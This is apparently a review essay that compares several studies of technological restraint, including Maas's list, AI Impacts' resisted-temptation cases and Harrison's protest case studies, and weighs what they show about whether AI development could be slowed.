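This is a good argument for looking beyond treaties, which tend to dominate discussions of how to restrain a technology, but it is a weaker guide to what would work. An institutional quarrel may stop a project precisely because nobody planned the quarrel, and an outsider who tried to start one could easily strengthen the project's supporters. Mistaken pessimism is also awkward to use. Officials who believe that a technology will not work may stop funding it, but that belief is difficult to maintain against the evidence once the technology is on sale.

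Maas also makes a bolder claim, that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than rational self-interest would predict and often better than people expected at the time. The comparison with expectations is plausible for several of his examples, since many people thought these technologies were inevitable. The comparison with self-interest would require an estimate of what each actor stood to gain from going ahead. Radiological weapons don't support it, because a self-interested government with a limited budget and hydrogen bombs would probably have dropped them too.

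### Maas's own caution

Maas called the essay an initial primer and said he did not yet believe that restraint was warranted or that it compared well with other ways of governing AI. He noted that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have usually wanted advanced AI to be built eventually, because safe systems could bring scientific progress and wealth and help deal with other threats to humanity's survival. In his view, giving up some forms of AI permanently might make sense if the chance of making them safe were extremely small, and the case for containment grows stronger as that chance falls.

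He is similarly cautious about whether restraint would work, writing that the history is not a blueprint and that some features that helped in the past seem weaker or missing in AI. He wants people to study restraint so that it is available as a backup, and to be less pessimistic about it without becoming very optimistic.

### What a longlist can do

A broad, lightly checked list is useful at the start of an investigation. It reveals causes of restraint that a researcher who looked only at arms control treaties would miss, such as a mistaken belief about the law or a shortage of suitable hardware. It also helps researchers choose cases for closer study. Including too much is better than including too little at this stage, because researchers can discard bad candidates later but may overlook cases that were left out.

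Such a list is unreliable as evidence until someone has checked it. The 160 candidates could include 100 sound cases of restraint, or only 15. Maas's point that many cases probably went unrecorded doesn't show how many of the existing entries are sound. Like Grace's list, his also has no denominator, so it can't show how often restraint occurs.

The scores do not solve this problem. Suppose a researcher had to give radiological weapons a single score for restraint. None of the three states deployed them, which suggests a high score, but by the end they had little reason to want them, which suggests a low one. Britain might deserve a higher score than the superpowers because the public and some scientists objected. These details would be lost in a single number, and two careful people could disagree widely about what it should be.

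Many of the entries also describe what happened in one or two countries. Few people doubt that a government can cancel its own project. The harder question for AI is whether the rest of the world would then go without the technology, or at least get it much later. Answering it requires following each technology across borders. For radiological weapons, historians have now compared five countries, and readers can learn more about rivalry and restraint from that work than from the length of the list.

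## AI Impacts' case studies of resisted technological temptations

Maas's list was broad and Grace's was quick, and neither author worked out what the listed technologies would have been worth. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts tried to do so for three technologies in early 2023: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect people. His colleague Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, then drew general lessons from the results. AI Impacts later retitled this essay *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

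### The definition and the method

AI Impacts defines a resisted technological temptation as a case where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. The definition covers a company that drops a profitable pesticide to protect other people's rivers, but not one that drops it for fear of lawsuits, because that company would have to pay the damages. This definition is considerably stricter than Grace's test because hers does not consider who would have profited.

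The project examines when such concerns can overcome a large, concrete incentive. The concerns may be ethical, about risks to other people who have no recourse, or about risks that the decision-maker does not believe in. In the last case, an executive may still hold back because other people believe in the danger and can stop him.

Researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, choose a promising one, and then answer a fixed set of questions about it, including how much value people gave up and what caused them to do so. Using the same questions each time would make the cases comparable and let outsiders add cases of their own. In October 2023, AI Impacts still described the guide containing these questions as forthcoming, and its wiki's site map has no page for it.

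The list does not seem to have grown since its last dated revision, in October 2023. Its eleven plausible cases range from narrow ones, such as airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, to very broad categories, such as weapons of various kinds and the dietary restrictions of most human cultures.

AI Impacts listed three more entries separately, as other failures to pursue value selfishly: the "AI winters", when interest in AI research collapsed; the delay in nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War; and Excalibur, presumably the American project for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. By autumn 2023 the group had moved on to case studies of safety standards, according to one of its newsletters.

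### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the planet's environment on a large scale to counteract climate change. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) covers the most discussed version, putting reflective particles into the stratosphere so that less sunlight reaches the ground. He estimates that this would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and, by mid-century, prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in damage from warming. He puts the indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and perhaps poorer crops, at about $100 billion a year or less.

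No country has tried solar geoengineering. Heninger describes opposition at three levels, each of which blocks the next. Scientists first proposed the idea in 1974, but a taboo limited publication to one or two papers a year until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist and journal editor, published a paper on it. By 2009, more than 50 papers were appearing each year.

Researchers planned two outdoor geoengineering experiments after 2010 but carried out neither, partly because of protests. Heninger gives two main causes. First, most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and their reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, do not recommend experiments, so government agencies rarely fund any. Second, when somebody proposes an experiment, certain environmental groups lobby advisory committees and governments to refuse permission,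 working with indigenous groups where they can.

Heninger thinks ignorance is the most effective obstacle to geoengineering. Governments will not act without outdoor experiments that measure the risks, and the experiments do not happen. Korzekwa points out that this is circular, since one objection to the experiments is that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe. Heninger thinks the two usual arguments against deployment do not fully explain why governments hold back. The first is that countries would stop cutting emissions if they had an easier remedy, but he replies that countries are not cutting emissions as a rational actor would anyway, so it is hard to predict how they would respond. The second is that no international body exists to govern geoengineering and prevent conflicts over it, but large countries often pursue their own interests when the law is unclear.

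Heninger's estimate of the forgone value depends on his judgement that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of letting the climate warm. Others are less confident. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, warn that geoengineering could have dramatic unforeseen consequences if nobody investigates them first. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* notes that it would only mask the effect of greenhouse gases and might commit the world to continuing it for many decades.

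The engineering may also be harder than the cost estimate implies. In *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, Hack, McNeill and colleagues (2025) studied mineral particles that might replace sulphates. Energy Daily reports that the particles tend to clump together and then reflect much less light. If these doubts are justified, people gave up less than the trillions Heninger estimated. But most of the doubts are also reasons to do more research, which opponents have prevented.

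Restraint on geoengineering research has since weakened. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that the idea has gained respectability as warming has accelerated, and that some scientists, officials and business leaders are calling for tests. Chalmin (2026), who writes for a group that opposes geoengineering, says in *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that funding for research on stratospheric geoengineering is rising "massively".

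The startup Make Sunsets did not wait for research. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* recounts that in April 2022 the company launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California, hoping they would burst and begin to cool the planet. This was almost a year before Heninger wrote that nobody was doing outdoor experiments, though the launch was closer to a tiny deployment than an experiment.

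Solar radiation modification still has not been deployed at large scale, and some legislatures want to prevent it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026, many US states considered bills to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment. Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment.

### Nuclear power

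Nuclear power is useful for studying the causes of restraint because countries with access to similar technology made very different choices. AI Impacts' second *Resisted Technological Temptation* study (2023), also by Heninger, compares four of them. France did not resist at all. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government announced a huge building programme without public or parliamentary debate, and France now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

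Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. In Germany, local opposition to a plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement, and nobody started building a reactor after 1982. Angela Merkel's government reversed an earlier plan to phase out nuclear power, then adopted its own phase-out plan after Fukushima. The last German reactors closed in April 2023.

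The United States almost stopped building nuclear reactors without ever deciding to give up nuclear power. Protesters got a plant at Bodega Bay, California, cancelled in the early 1960s, but the movement that grew from such campaigns failed to defeat nuclear power nationally. Safety rules did more than protests to curb construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, partly because regulators changed the rules during construction. When Heninger wrote, only two reactors begun after 1978 had started up.

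Heninger does not know whether activists intended this. The regulator may have had no reason to care whether anybody built new plants. In that case, the American case resembles strep A vaccines, where a safety rule restricted more than its makers seem to have wanted.

He estimates that the United States gave up $16 billion in value a year, or about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. The country uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. He assumes that a fifth of this, 800 million megawatt-hours, could switch to nuclear power without much rebuilding of the grid, since coal, gas and wind had recently gained or lost shares of roughly that size. He also assumes that under better regulation nuclear electricity would cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal.

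The $20 is the weakest part of the calculation. One source for it is a book by a critic of nuclear regulation, who thinks nuclear power could cost $30 per megawatt-hour when coal costs $50. Heninger also makes an estimate using the investment bank Lazard's range of nuclear costs, which includes $150. Construction accounts for about 80% of the total, and South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American cost. At Korean prices, the construction part falls from $120 to $30, and the total from $150 to $60.

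Lazard's range for coal is roughly $70 to $160, so the saving could be from $10 to $100, and the annual benefit from $8 billion to $80 billion. The method also assumes that better regulation would bring American costs down to Korean ones, although wages and experience probably explain some of the gap.

The choice of coal as the comparison matters even more, because nuclear power would save little or no money compared with natural gas. By 2022, coal produced only about a fifth of American electricity, so nuclear power would have to replace all coal power to save the full $16 billion.

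Heninger adds the harm from burning the fuel. Coal causes about 25 deaths from air pollution and accidents per million megawatt-hours, and gas about 3. Replacing 800 million megawatt-hours would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year if the plants burned coal and about 2,000 if they burned gas. It would also avoid $20 billion to $30 billion a year in climate damage. The American estimate exceeds the general range in the project's list of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

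The German figures are more reliable because they come from a study of plants that closed. Shutting half of the country's reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs, caused $1.8 billion in climate damage and led to 1,100 early deaths from air pollution. In return, Germany saved about $0.2 billion a year by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents. For Italy, Heninger relies on a remark by a pro-nuclear government, which is not a neutral source, that the 1987 decision had cost more than €50 billion.

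Germany has gone through with its decision, but attitudes elsewhere have softened. In June 2025 the World Bank ended its ban on funding nuclear energy, according to a headline on the news site Slashdot, *World Bank Lifts Ban on Funding Nuclear Energy in Boost to Industry*. This may help poorer countries build reactors, but it doesn't address construction costs in the United States or voters' objections in Italy.

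### Trials that deliberately infect people

In a conventional vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate some of a very large group of people and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, so they need far fewer people and can often finish within weeks, as *How deliberately giving people illnesses is supercharging medicine* explains.

AI Impacts dates the restraint from 1974, when a US law created institutional review boards, the committees that approve or reject research on people. It explains the restraint by "asymmetric justice". Board members have good reason to refuse a trial because people blame them if they approve it and a volunteer dies, but not if patients die because a vaccine came late.

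For covid, the project's list puts the loss at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives. Korzekwa's estimate is vaguer and seems lower. He writes that challenge trials might have got vaccines to people over a month sooner, saving "many thousands of lives" and billions or trillions of dollars.

The length of the delay could account for much of the difference. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study which found that challenge trials would have got vaccines licensed one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. If each death took ten years of life, to use a round number, one month would have saved 72,000 people and eight months 576,000. On that assumption, vaccines would have had to arrive more than a month sooner to reach the list's range, and more than eight months sooner to reach its upper end.

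Some doctors doubt that the trials would have saved much time. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, Kirsten Lyke of the University of Maryland points out that American researchers managed to run conventional trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine. Covid was spreading so widely that volunteers soon caught it naturally. Angela Huttner, a physician in Geneva, thought beforehand that the benefits would not justify infecting anyone, and the studies' limited results confirmed her view.

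Institutions did consider the idea seriously. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes three efforts to set up covid challenge studies, one by the drug company Johnson & Johnson, one by the US National Institutes of Health and one in Britain. According to *Human challenge trials hold promise for next-generation COVID vaccines* (Plotkin and Morrison, 2022), researchers pursued such studies extensively in Britain but ran none in the United States. Nobody tested a covid vaccine this way until several vaccines had been approved.

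Plotkin and Morrison report that nearly 40,000 people from more than 160 countries expressed interest in volunteering. *Study Results Show Public Support for Alternative Vaccine Design* describes a survey in several countries that found broad support for faster trial designs. Joshua Kalla, one of the survey's researchers, suggests that review boards may misjudge what ordinary people find acceptable. If so, a rule that began in public outrage over past experiments is still being applied to trials the public no longer objects to.

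Challenge trials were always rare but not forbidden, and they have become more common. Korzekwa counts at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018, little more than one a year. PharmaVoice reports that about 30 now begin each year, though the two counts may define challenge trials differently. They still make up only 2% of infectious disease trials. A December 2025 magazine editorial was headlined *Human challenge trials have never been more popular*. The restraint has clearly loosened, and covid seems to have been a large part of the reason.

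### Korzekwa's lessons

Korzekwa warns that he writes with somewhat more confidence than he has. He also has only three cases, which Heninger chose because they looked promising, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same pressures fail to stop a technology. The closest thing to a comparison is France, which also had anti-nuclear protests but built nuclear plants anyway.

Korzekwa gives most weight to social norms, especially when regulators can enforce them. He writes that an oil executive who paid to spray particles into the sky to protect his business "sounds like a Bond movie villain". If Pfizer had infected volunteers with covid in defiance of the regulator and medical ethics, he expects it would have suffered worse than a fine. Doctors would have shunned the company, and it might not have survived.

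He acknowledges that such norms have limits. Governments and companies break them when they think they can do so secretly, and what is normal in France may be unacceptable in Italy. The Make Sunsets case also shows that a norm enforced through professional reputation does little to restrain an entrepreneur who has no standing among climate scientists to lose.

Scientists have particular influence while a technology is young, because politicians and the public defer to what they take to be the official scientific view. Scientific communities are small and international, which may be why geoengineering research stalled in so many places at once. These traits also make scientists' restraint fragile, as when one eminent editor ended a three-decade taboo on publishing about geoengineering.

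Korzekwa is less sure how much accidents and scandals matter. Opponents of nuclear power still bring up Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials bring up the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Such events may have changed the course of these technologies, or they may just be handy examples for people who would have objected anyway. Korzekwa thinks both could be true.

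Heninger's country histories help separate the two. In Italy and Germany, the decisive votes and closures came soon after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and Merkel's government had only recently defended its reactors, which is strong evidence that the accidents mattered. In the United States, protests began in the early 1960s and costs were rising by about 1970, well before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Restraint can therefore happen without an accident, though an accident can bring the decision forward.

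Korzekwa extends the point about review boards to regulators in general. He finds it impressive that regulators can keep a technology out of use even when doing so costs many billions of dollars. He thinks one reason is that they get blamed for harm but get little credit for benefits. He does not know whether anyone designed the system this way.

His last lesson is that restricting the use of a technology also slows its development. Production costs normally fall as manufacturers make more of something, and nuclear power followed this pattern until around 1970. After that, regulation and protest led to fewer plants and fewer small experiments with new designs. Engineers therefore learned less about building reactors cheaply and safely, and high costs became another reason not to build them.

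Reactor costs also rose in France, though much more gradually, while the country was building many reactors, so a lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation. Korzekwa is uncertain whether the lesson applies to challenge trials, but he suspects that researchers would run them better if they had run more.

### Who would have gained

The project's main weakness, which Korzekwa acknowledges, is that the actors who held back might not have gained much from these technologies, even though the world would have, so they may have had little to resist. He calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and he cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

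Geoengineering has the widest gap between the two figures. Heninger goes through four kinds of actor that might do it.

| Who might do it | What they would gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A broad group of countries | Most of the $1–10 trillion a year, by mid-century | Reaching an agreement |
| A large country | Around $10 billion a year, after costs | Too little research on the risks |
| A coastal city | Less flooding | Levees and dikes cost the same or less |
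| A private oil company | Little, if anything, after costs | Public backlash and lost markets |

He thinks a large country is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose it spent $10 billion a year, his upper estimate of the direct cost, and came out $10 billion ahead. It would get back $2 for every dollar it spent, while the world as a whole would get back at least $100. A return of $2 is still attractive, but a cautious government could easily decide it wasn't worth the risk and the diplomatic trouble.

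The national figure may be too low. Heninger bases it on what large countries now spend on climate policy and what they say they gain from it, whereas the global figure is an estimate of future damage. A country that suffered a tenth of that damage would save $100 billion to $1 trillion a year by mid-century. On that basis, the temptation is large but mostly lies in the future. Korzekwa is therefore not surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering while warming still does fairly little damage. He thinks the lack of research does need explaining, since research would cost very little by comparison.

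The companies that made covid vaccines had even less to gain from speed. Demand was not changing quickly, so Pfizer and Moderna might have sold about as many doses if they had started two months earlier. The firms would have earned almost nothing from the extra lives saved, despite the enormous value to patients. Strep A vaccines had the same problem.

Korzekwa offers some evidence on the other side. Drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so they have reason to want cheaper ones. Health agencies exist partly to save lives, and officials' reputations suffer when a pandemic drags on. Governments also pay for solar panels and obesity research, which suggests they care about benefits they cannot sell. These incentives are real, but nobody has quantified them.

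Germany's nuclear closures are the strongest example on this point. The $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs fell largely on Germany's own electricity system, and the government gave up working reactors rather than a speculative benefit. But the closures do not fit the rest of the definition easily. A meltdown in Germany would have harmed Germans, so the country was protecting itself as well as others. The companies that owned the reactors fit better, because they would have kept the profits while other people bore much of the harm from an accident. However, the companies did not choose the closures, which the government forced on them.

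## Charlie Harrison's comparison of cases in which protest played a part

Germany's government closed the country's reactors under pressure from voters and protesters. Charlie Harrison studied this kind of restraint, in which people who do not control a technology press others to give it up. He looked at campaigns against earlier technologies to learn whether protests against AI could work. He did the research in 2023 as a summer project with the Existential Risk Alliance, a research programme. He spent two to five hours on each case, except for genetically modified (GM) crops, which he studied separately and in much more depth.

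### How Harrison chose the cases

Harrison compares each technology with AI by what drives its development and why people want to restrain it. For the first, he considers who is building it and how much intellectual, strategic, commercial and public value it has. For the second, he considers whether people fear a catastrophe, whether some event has already demonstrated the danger, and how much the public would lose by going without the technology. The technology must also have attracted protest, which he defines broadly enough to include an open letter.

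Harrison gives the number of his cases as both six and seven. Six is right if each case is a technology: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) and GM crops. He says seven when introducing a colour-coded table of how closely each technology resembles AI, where he may have split one of the six in two. The difference has little effect on his findings, since he makes separate estimates for eleven outcomes.

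Harrison states his rules, so readers can argue with his choices, which is difficult with an unfiltered list. He also names four cases he rejected. One was Operation Popeye, the American programme to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, which ended two days after a journalist exposed it. He rejected it because he found no record of large protests against it. Another was a group of 61 automated systems, for tasks such as detecting fraud and recognising faces, that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020. Protest was important in many of those cancellations, but he thought the motive for building the systems, more efficient government, was too unlike the motives behind AI. This exclusion is surprising because facial recognition is itself a form of AI.

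His other two exclusions are more of a problem, because removing cases in which protest contributed little makes protest look more effective in the cases that remain. More than 30 groups lobbied against the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, before the US Senate cut its funding in 1971. Harrison left it out partly because technical difficulties and rising costs may have mattered more than protest. He also left out an American project to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions, because it ended mainly for commercial and political reasons.

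### Measuring the influence of protest

Harrison is the only one of the four compilers who tries to quantify what caused the restraint. He uses counterfactual influence, which is the probability of an outcome with protest minus its probability without protest. If a planned experiment has an 80% chance of being cancelled with protest and a 35% chance without it, the influence of protest is 45 percentage points. A researcher who is unsure about both probabilities might give a range, such as 30 to 60 points.

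These ranges confused at least one reader because each looked like a pair of probabilities, one with protest and one without. Harrison explained that both ends of a range are estimates of the difference between those probabilities. The difference also doesn't measure how likely the outcome was. Protest has an influence of 45 points whether it raises the chance of cancellation from 5% to 50% or from 50% to 95%.

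Harrison first calculated the measure incorrectly, by subtracting the probability without protest from 100%, apparently because the outcomes had happened. Jobst Heitzig, a commenter, objected that an event can happen without having been certain to happen. In the example, the old method would give 100 minus 35, or 65 points, which is 20 too many. Harrison edited the study in response but did not say whether he had lowered his estimates or only changed the definition. If he kept the old numbers, they are probably too high.

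| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's pause on approving new GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
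| Early national bans on CFCs | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's nuclear disarmament | 5–15 |
| End of Sweden's nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs, 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison's estimates are lower for outcomes further removed from the protesters. He thinks the American campaign for a nuclear freeze did more to change Reagan's position than to produce the later treaties. Similarly, environmental groups helped publicise the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, which led to the first national bans. But by the time governments tightened the international rules, manufacturers had begun to see profits in substitutes.

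Harrison's highest estimate of protest's influence is for tougher British emissions targets, which he credits the protest group Extinction Rebellion with helping to bring about. These targets are hardly technological restraint, because a target is only a promise to use less fossil fuel. He also thinks the protests brought Britain's net zero pledge forward by one to three years. The measure is therefore ambiguous, because protest may have greatly influenced whether Britain made the pledge by 2019 but barely affected whether it ever made one.

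All these numbers are Harrison's own judgements. He gives reasons for them but no calculation, and he doesn't say how confident he is that the true figure lies within each range. He discloses that he has taken part in several AI protests and says he tried to limit the effect on his work. None of his ranges includes zero, although a protest can achieve nothing or even backfire. Independent estimates by a second researcher would have given readers some idea of how much the numbers depend on Harrison's views.

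### The balloon that did not fly

SCoPEx and SPICE were the two most prominent outdoor experiments planned for stratospheric geoengineering, and neither went ahead. According to SRM360's *SCoPEx*, Harvard scientists first proposed SCoPEx in 2014 to observe how particles mix and spread in the stratosphere. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory behind the project, planned a flight for June 2021 to test the steering, power and communications of its balloon platform, without releasing any particles. The group chose a launch site in Kiruna, in northern Sweden, partly because no American operator could offer a suitable flight that summer.

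Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, an indigenous people whom the team had not consulted. *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023), a study of the dispute, reports that the Saami Council knew nothing about geoengineering until February 2021, when two campaigning organisations, the Indigenous Environmental Network and the ETC Group, alerted it to the flight. Environmental groups had already written to Swedish ministers. On 24 February the Council sent its own letter, which demanded cancellation, warned of catastrophic consequences and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society.

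About a month later, the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. It acted in agreement with Harvard's advisory committee for the project, according to SEJ's *Test Flight for Sunlight-Blocking Research Is Canceled*. Harrison infers from the timing that public advocacy was probably the main reason. He misdates the letter to 2022, but he is right that the decision came within weeks of it. *Dimming the midnight sun* also concludes that the Council's intervention contributed directly to the cancellation.

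The timing does not rule out other causes. The committee was already reviewing the flight, and the team had promised not to launch without its approval. Low, Baum and Sovacool (2022), in *Taking it outside*, report that the committee had also recommended a public consultation that the team considered too restrictive. The committee might therefore have delayed the flight even without the protests. The protesters were also lucky that they had to persuade only the launch company rather than Harvard. The company launched balloons for many customers and probably had little to lose by turning one away.

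Harrison's estimate of 30 to 60 points is plausible for the flight, but the end of the whole experiment is harder to explain. Harvard announced the end of the experiment in March 2024, five months after Harrison published his study. Frank Keutsch, who led the project, said it was time to focus on other research, according to Scientific American. His colleague David Keith had left for the University of Chicago the year before. Keith told Frumkin and Peng, in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*, that critical news coverage and pressure from activists had made it harder to go ahead. Harvard is still studying solar geoengineering in other ways.

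SPICE was a British project that planned to spray water from a balloon about a kilometre up, to test equipment that might one day deliver particles to the stratosphere. Its organisers announced the test in mid-September 2011 and postponed it on 26 September. The ETC Group published an open letter against it later that day, so the letter can't have caused the postponement, although the organisers had expected opposition. More than 50 organisations eventually signed the letter.

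The team cancelled the test in April 2012. Matthew Watson, its lead scientist, said the reason was a conflict of interest, because some of the engineers had applied for a patent on a balloon, but the ETC Group took credit for the cancellation. Harrison's lower estimate for SPICE, 10 to 30 points, reflects these competing explanations.

Harrison also believes that hostility to such experiments has produced an unofficial moratorium among universities. The exceptions he knows of were tiny and took place outside universities. Make Sunsets, the startup that launched balloons in Mexico, released less than 10 grams of sulphur per flight. An independent researcher in Britain carried out two secret releases with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes a less complete restraint, in which publicly visible experiments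 meet strong resistance while similar work advances in less visible settings. Some of the protests may have led researchers to make their work less visible.

### Europe's pause on new GM crops

In a reply to a reader, Harrison suggested that GM crops might be the best match for AI, because companies expected large profits and no disaster had shown the crops to be dangerous. He also knows this case far better than the others, having spent 70 to 80 hours on its history and surveyed six expert historians for his companion study, *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*.

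Scientists first spliced genes into bacteria in 1973, and GM crops were on sale by 1992. Activists had questioned their safety since the 1980s, with little success. In the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what the technology was, and Europe had essentially no rules on it until 1990.

Public opinion turned against GM crops between 1996 and 1999. The crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, during the scare over mad cow disease, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep became news in February 1997. Neither story was about GM food, but newspapers began to write about GM crops much more often and with more hostility. Opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

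The protests were small, and Harrison found none from the late 1990s that involved tens of thousands of people. But activists were good at getting attention, for example by dressing as superheroes to occupy the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto. They also tried to make research more expensive by destroying crops in field trials, often secretly. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

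Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, campaigned against supermarkets that sold GM food. The British chain Iceland stopped using GM ingredients in March 1998, and other major supermarkets had followed by the spring of 1999. This showed politicians that shoppers preferred conventional food, or at least that retailers thought so.

Many European governments had banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new ones, which was enough to stall approvals across the EU. Harrison dates the end of this unofficial pause to 2002. Stricter labelling rules also came in. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

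Europe's restraint on GM products applied mainly to approving and growing new crops. A commenter, Mikhail Samin, pointed out that Europe officially imports many GM products, and Harrison replied that he had not known this.

Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the pause by 30 to 50 percentage points. Circumstances strongly favored the campaigners. Opposition was already strong in the five countries that later blocked approvals, Green parties were in government in several places, and national governments could set their own rules. The supermarket campaigns reinforced a trend that had begun with the national bans of 1997. These conditions might have led to some restrictions without protest, although earlier campaigning had probably helped create some of the conditions. This history is consistent with a large but not decisive role for protest.

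Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto's market value exceeded $25 billion. But the companies would have received most of the profit, while shoppers could expect only slightly cheaper food. Value capture was therefore low for the voters who wanted the pause and the governments that imposed it. Genetic engineering in medicine offered people much more, and the public supported it. GM crops also had little strategic importance, as Harrison acknowledges, so a government could restrict them without worrying about helping a military rival.

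Harrison is studying whether protest works, so he deliberately leaves the merits of each cause out of his comparison. He agrees that Europe regulated GM crops too heavily and accepts the scientific consensus that they are safe. He expects an AI pause to be hard to achieve in the short term, mainly because AI protesters lack the political allies that the campaign against GM crops had.

### Nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan and Sweden

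Harrison includes two countries because their governments gave up nuclear weapons, or the attempt to build them, despite having strategic reasons to continue. Kazakhstan inherited a large arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It first agreed to disarm, but in 1992 President Nazarbayev suggested keeping the weapons for a time, citing fear of Russia and the technical difficulty of removing them. The United States provided money and expertise to dismantle them, and they were gone by 1995.

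The protests had begun earlier and were about nuclear testing. In 1989 a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of that year's 18 planned tests, and the test site closed two years later. Harrison has good evidence that protesters helped close the site, but much less that they affected the later decision about the arsenal, so his modest estimate of 5 to 15 points is appropriate.

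Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb from the 1940s and could have built one by the late 1950s, but it formally abandoned the programme in 1968. Its leaders had come to think that a small arsenal would deter few enemies and might draw the country into a war. The governing Social Democrats also wanted the money for the welfare state. Public opinion had turned against the bomb, and going ahead would have split the party. Protest groups strengthened this opposition, but Harrison had not looked at the case closely and is unsure how much they mattered. His estimate ranges from 1 to 15 points, and the low end would mean they had almost no influence.

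### The protests that are missing

In every case in Harrison's table, protesters got at least part of what they wanted. He therefore cannot say how often protest works or what distinguishes successful campaigns from failed ones. A study of failed protests against similar technologies would help answer both questions.

Low and colleagues come closer to this for climate experiments. They screened 44 experiments and examined 21 in detail, including some that went ahead despite opposition. One was Lohafex, a 2009 German-Indian experiment that added iron to the Southern Ocean to feed plankton, which absorb carbon. Campaigners accused Germany of breaking international guidelines, much as others later appealed to Sweden's reputation over SCoPEx. German ministries halted the work and requested independent reviews. The reviews supported the scientists, who resumed the experiment and had their data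 within weeks.

Other experiments avoided confrontation. In 2020, Australian researchers tested a way of brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef, with the consent of the area's indigenous custodians and without presenting the work as geoengineering. Campaigners were slow to object. Low and colleagues chose most of their cases for being controversial or instructive, so the cases can't be used to calculate a success rate either. But they suggest that opposition is easier to overcome when a government is willing to defend a project or its organisers get local consent first.

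Harrison's sample may also leave out successes. One commenter suggested that Maas's point about abandoned weapons applies to protest too, and Harrison agreed. On this view, people may overlook a campaign that stopped a technology early, because they assume the technology would have failed anyway.

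## What each list counts as restraint, and what it leaves out

Whether a list includes a technology that campaigners stopped early depends partly on the compiler's inclusion rule. The four compilers used different rules, and none decided in advance how to treat borderline cases. The table gives each rule as its compiler wrote it. Where a rule leaves a question open, the answer comes from the entries the compiler accepted.

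| | Maas | Grace | AI Impacts | Harrison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the technology be valuable? | No threshold, though many entries looked strategically promising | Yes, but the value can go to anyone | Yes, to the actor that holds back | Several kinds of value count towards its likeness to AI |
| Must someone have decided against it? | No | Not exactly, but somebody's concern must have slowed it | Yes | Yes, and protest must have played a possible part |
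| Must the motive be risk or ethics? | No | Yes, safety or ethics | Yes, and the harm must fall mainly on others | No, but motives like those of AI protesters count in its favour |
| Does delay count? | Yes | Yes, if drastic | Apparently, since challenge trials qualify | Yes |
| Is one country enough? | Yes | Apparently, since a US vaccine rule qualifies | Yes | Yes |

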